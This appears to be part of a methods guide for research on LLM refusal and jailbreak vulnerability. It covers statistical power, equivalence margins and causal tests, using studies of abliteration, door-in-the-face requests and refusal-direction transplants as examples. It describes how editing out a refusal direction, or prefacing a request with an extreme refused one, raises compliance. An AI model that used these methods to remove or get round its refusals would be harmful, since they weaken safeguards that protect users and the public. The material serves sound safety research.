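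The human check needs enough labels for each model. Chang and colleagues required their judge to be at least 85% accurate overall and 75% accurate on every model, and decided beforehand to relabel everything with a new judge if the first failed on any model. The judge passed, scoring 88.0% overall and 78.2% on the worst model. But the check had only about 80 responses per model, weighted unequally, and for either of two models, changing a single human label would have lowered the judge's accuracy below 75%. With 100 equally weighted labels per combination, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 points, small enough to check a large reversal but not a close one.

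The reference pairs help readers judge how large the main result is. If, for example, X's lead changes by 55 points between the small and large models, 4 points between the two near-identical models, and 50 points between the unrelated ones, then the family's two models are no more alike in this respect than models from different developers. The mechanism tests should use these pairs too. If the small model's refusal direction works just as well in another developer's model, the shared control isn't specific to the family.

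### A plan protects only what it specifies

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied what else changes when a model's weights are edited to remove its refusal direction. He compared an original and an edited model in each of two families, Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Each model made 5,400 predictions of whether a Polish share would rise or fall over a week. The original models never refused this task, so any difference is a side effect of the edit.

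Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data. As he expected, the edited models predicted rises more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. He also expected the original models to report confidence of 0.45 or below more often than the edited ones, but hardly any answer from any model was that low, so there was almost nothing to compare. The third prediction was about words that express doubt. He hadn't fixed the word list before the run, so he reports that result as exploratory. A small pilot on separate data would probably have shown that the confidence threshold was too low.

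He also checked the exact text that reached each model. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its system prompt, so he discarded all its answers and collected them again. In an earlier pilot, the original and edited models had been compressed with different methods, and the main finding, that the edit removed doubt, did not hold up on uncompressed models. A small and a large model can also differ unintentionally in both chat template and compression method.

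Thresholds are more useful when the researcher also drafts, in advance, the sentence that will report each possible result. Chang and colleagues predicted that two models from one pretraining run would agree more closely than same-recipe pairs, even if the two models' safety data differed. They wrote down three possible readings, the least favourable being that their claim holds only for models with the same safety training. The correlation was 0.558, far below the 0.811 they had to beat, so they limited the claim.

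### Crossing attacks, models and interventions

To test the difference between models, and not just each model separately, a study needs to give every model the same requests under the same conditions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, did this with nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The 60 questions asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. Each model received every question both on its own and after a more extreme version in the same conversation, which it usually refused. Jordan ran every question ten times in each condition.

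Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after the extreme version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan subtracted Gemini's change from Opus's on each question and got an average gap of 59.5 points, with a 95% interval of 47.5 to 71.7. The gap was positive on 50 questions and negative on one, so a few unusual questions can't have produced it.

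One can test whether a condition has the same effect on all nine models. Jordan reports such a test for a condition in which the model first answered a harmless question on the same topic. The test statistic was 77.2, whereas about 8 would be typical if the effect were the same on every model.

Jordan's results also show why a plan should name the baseline. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 complied 29.8% of the time when asked directly, 0.3% after the harmless question, and 13.8% after the extreme request. The extreme request lowered compliance by 16 points compared with asking directly, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with the harmless question. Similarly, a jailbreak can be compared with the bare request or with the same request in a harmless wrapper of similar length.

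Jordan had access only to the models' behaviour, so could not test what happens inside them. With open models, the researcher can add the intervention as a third factor. In the running example, X's lead is 30 points on the small model and −25 on the large one, a change of 55 points. The researcher then gives the small model the large one's projections, using the edit that Chang and colleagues applied to models of equal size. The figures for the edited model are invented.

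| Model and edit | Attack X | Attack Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no edit | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Small, with the large model's projections | 35% | 40% | −5 points |
| Small, with those values on the wrong prompts | 52% | 24% | 28 points |
| Large, no edit | 20% | 45% | −25 points |

The edit closes 35 points of the 55-point gap between the small model's lead and the large model's. Putting the values on the wrong prompts moves the small model's lead by only 2 points, so the result depends on which prompt gets which value.

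Here the wrong-prompt control has to mix values from both attacks. If the researcher shuffled the values only among prompts that use the same attack, each attack would keep its average projection, and the lead might move about as much as with the correct values. That version is also worth running, because it tests whether each attack's average effect on the signal is enough to explain the change. The researcher should also run the edit in the other direction, since the large model might respond less to the small one's projections.

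### More requests do not make more models

Thousands of requests to one small and one large model still give a single pair of models. Suppose the researcher wants to know how X's lead differs between the two sizes in general, and can train k separate models of each size. If σ is the standard deviation of the lead between models of one size, n the number of requests, and τ² the variance that a single request contributes, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

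2σ²/k + τ²/n

Using more requests shrinks the second term but not the first. With one model of each size, the first term stays at 2σ², and the data can't be used to estimate σ.

An interval computed by resampling prompts leaves out the variation between models. Chang and colleagues found a link of 0.362 at layer 11 between differences in projection and differences in vulnerability. Resampling prompts gave an interval of 0.339 to 0.382, while resampling the three base models gave one about five times as wide, from 0.267 to 0.494. The researchers had decided in advance that a value from 0.3 to 0.5 would count as a partial explanation, and that a lower value would be evidence that the difference lies elsewhere. The first interval supports the partial explanation, but the second leaves both readings open. The second interval is itself crude, because its ends are just the values for two of the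 three pairs of base models.

Repeated answers to one request raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one narrowed Jordan's interval for Opus 5 only from ±12.9 to ±8.6 points. Using 60 questions instead of 10, with ten answers each, narrowed it from ±19.4 to ±8.7 points. Some repeats add nothing because they are exact copies. When Jordan compared pairs of answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave to the same question in the same condition, 23% of the pairs were identical.

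### How many models a general claim needs

Based on the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, one model's score estimates the average vulnerability for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 points on the judge's scale. The recipe averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error is about as large as the differences of interest. This explains why 23.4% of the orderings are wrong when each recipe has only one model. The true error rate may be higher, because the "right" order comes from averages that include the models under test.

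With three base models per recipe, the standard error falls to 1.99 points (3.44 divided by the square root of 3). If models of two sizes vary as much as these do, the difference between one small and one large model has a standard error of about 4.9 points, or about 2.8 with three of each. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points would require about eight models of each size. For a difference of 10 points, two of each would be enough, but only if the spread between models is already known. Estimating the spread from the same few models would require more models.

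These figures are for average vulnerability. A claim that size changes the most effective attack is harder to support, because the best of 91 attack templates differs in 73% of pairs of models with the same recipe and size. If that rate applied to the attacks in a new study, ten separate small-large pairs would all have to disagree before chance became an unlikely explanation (0.73¹⁰ is about 4%). The order of two attacks chosen in advance is more stable, since a lead of more than 20 points reverses between same-recipe models in only 8.9% of cases. At that rate, two independent pairs would both reverse such a lead by chance about 0.8% of the time.

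Adding models takes far more compute than adding prompts, which helps explain why researchers add prompts instead. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU hours to pretrain one model with a billion parameters, about 30 to post-train it, and less than 2 to generate and judge its responses. Repeating only the post-training with new seeds takes much less compute than pretraining new models, but it measures only the variation from post-training, since every copy shares one pretraining run.

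The same limit applies to both design examples. In Fafuła's study, the edit lowered Gemma's reported confidence by 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale and raised Qwen's by 0.109. The intervals, which come from resampling the 18 weeks of predictions, are narrow and far apart, so the two edited models very probably differ on this task. Fafuła attributes the difference to the base models because one publisher made both edits. But he had only one edited model in each family, and the publisher's exact procedure isn't public, so the edits themselves may have differed. The change of sign was also exploratory, not one of his registered predictions.

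Jordan concludes that the effect of a refused request depends on the developer and model family, but results from the nine models only partly support this. The extreme request raised compliance on four Anthropic models by 13.7 to 36.5 points but lowered it by 16 points on Haiku 4.5. Someone who tested only one Anthropic model could have reported either an increase or a decrease for the whole family.

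### Showing that two effects are equivalent

A finding of "no significant difference" between two models' mechanisms doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, because a small study can get that result even when they differ greatly. For example, Chang and colleagues tested whether their judge's precision varied between data recipes and found no significant variation (p = 0.32). But they had only about 16 responses per recipe, and the measured precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.89. They note that the result is not evidence that the judge errs equally on all recipes.

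A claim of sameness requires an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researcher will treat as unimportant. Suppose the researcher has set a margin of 10 points in either direction. Removing the large model's own refusal direction makes it answer 90% of plain harmful requests, and removing the direction carried over from the small model makes it answer 86%. The usual equivalence test, at the 5% level, checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

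| Requests per condition | 95% interval for the difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −9 to 17 points | −7 to 15 points | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 1 to 7 points | 2 to 6 points | Yes | Yes |

With 50 requests, the researcher finds no significant difference but can't rule out one of 15 points. With 1,000, there is a significant difference, and it is too small to matter by the study's own standard. (The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. Using the same requests in both conditions would usually narrow the intervals.)

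The margin should be at least as wide as the ordinary variation between near-identical models. When Chang and colleagues checked whether their post-training reproduced Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, they allowed a difference of 3 points in refusal rate on each of seven prompt sources, and planned to stop and investigate if any source exceeded that limit. One exceeded it by 2.2 points. They disclose that they went ahead before finishing the investigation, partly because two of their own post-training seeds differed by even more on that source. For a follow-up test, they set the tolerance at 3 points or the largest difference among three of their own seeds, whichever was greater.

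That second rule is a good model for a margin, with two changes. The margin needs an upper limit, or a family whose models vary widely will pass almost any test. The margin should also apply to the whole interval, whereas Chang and colleagues compared only the measured difference with the tolerance.

Passing an equivalence test supports a claim only about the effect that the researcher measured, not about the whole mechanism.

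### What each result permits

The table lists the results from easiest to hardest. In each row, the sentence on the right needs evidence that the result doesn't provide.

| Result | Sentence it permits | Sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation works in both models, and removing a random direction does nothing | "Refusal in each model depends on a direction of its own." | "The models share a refusal mechanism." |
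| The small model's direction also controls refusal in the large one, and a map fitted on mismatched prompts fails | "The two models share a refusal control." | "The same components produce refusal in both." |
| The effects of the carried direction and the model's own do not differ significantly | "The study detected no difference." | "The two directions are equivalent." |
| The interval for that difference lies inside the margin | "The effects differ by less than 10 points." | "The mechanisms are identical." |
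| X leads on the small model and Y on the large one, on new requests and with equal effort | "The order of X and Y differs between these two models." | "Larger models are more vulnerable to Y." |
| Prompts with a higher projection in one model succeed less often on it than on the other | "Differences in the refusal signal go with differences in vulnerability." | "The signal causes the differences." |
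| Exchanging projections moves X's lead, and values on the wrong prompts do not | "Differences in this signal account for part of the change in X's lead between these models." | "The mechanism explains why models of this family differ." |

As with closure, the size of the shift in X's lead doesn't measure how much of the difference is due to refusal. To write that the mechanism explains "the difference" between these two models rather than "part of the difference", the researcher would have to show that X's lead in the edited small model matches its lead in the large model within a margin set in advance.

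### Families with only two or three public models

Requiring several pretraining runs per size rules out most claims about the effect of size in real model families, because most developers release only one model of each size. Comparing three public sizes doesn't solve the problem. Each size still has only one run, so any difference between sizes could equally be a difference between runs.

But many people need to know only about two particular models. A company that deploys both may want to find out whether safety tests on the small one also cover the large one. An interval over requests is right for that purpose, because the two models are not being treated as a sample from a larger group. The researcher can still test whether the order of attacks differs, whether a direction transfers and whether exchanging projections moves the lead.

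To support a broader claim, a researcher can test more families instead of doing more runs. The researcher fixes X and Y in advance and tests them on one small and one large model from each of several developers, counting each family as one observation. If six families are tested and X's lead is smaller on the large model in all of them, chance alone would produce complete agreement in either direction only about 3% of the time. That result would support a claim about larger models from such developers in general, though not about any one family.

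For a single pair of models, the result of the running example could read: "On 200 new requests, attack X led attack Y by 30 points on the small model and trailed it by 25 on the large one, a difference of 55 points. Giving the small model the large model's projections reduced X's lead there by 35 points. Because we tested only one model of each size, we cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the two."
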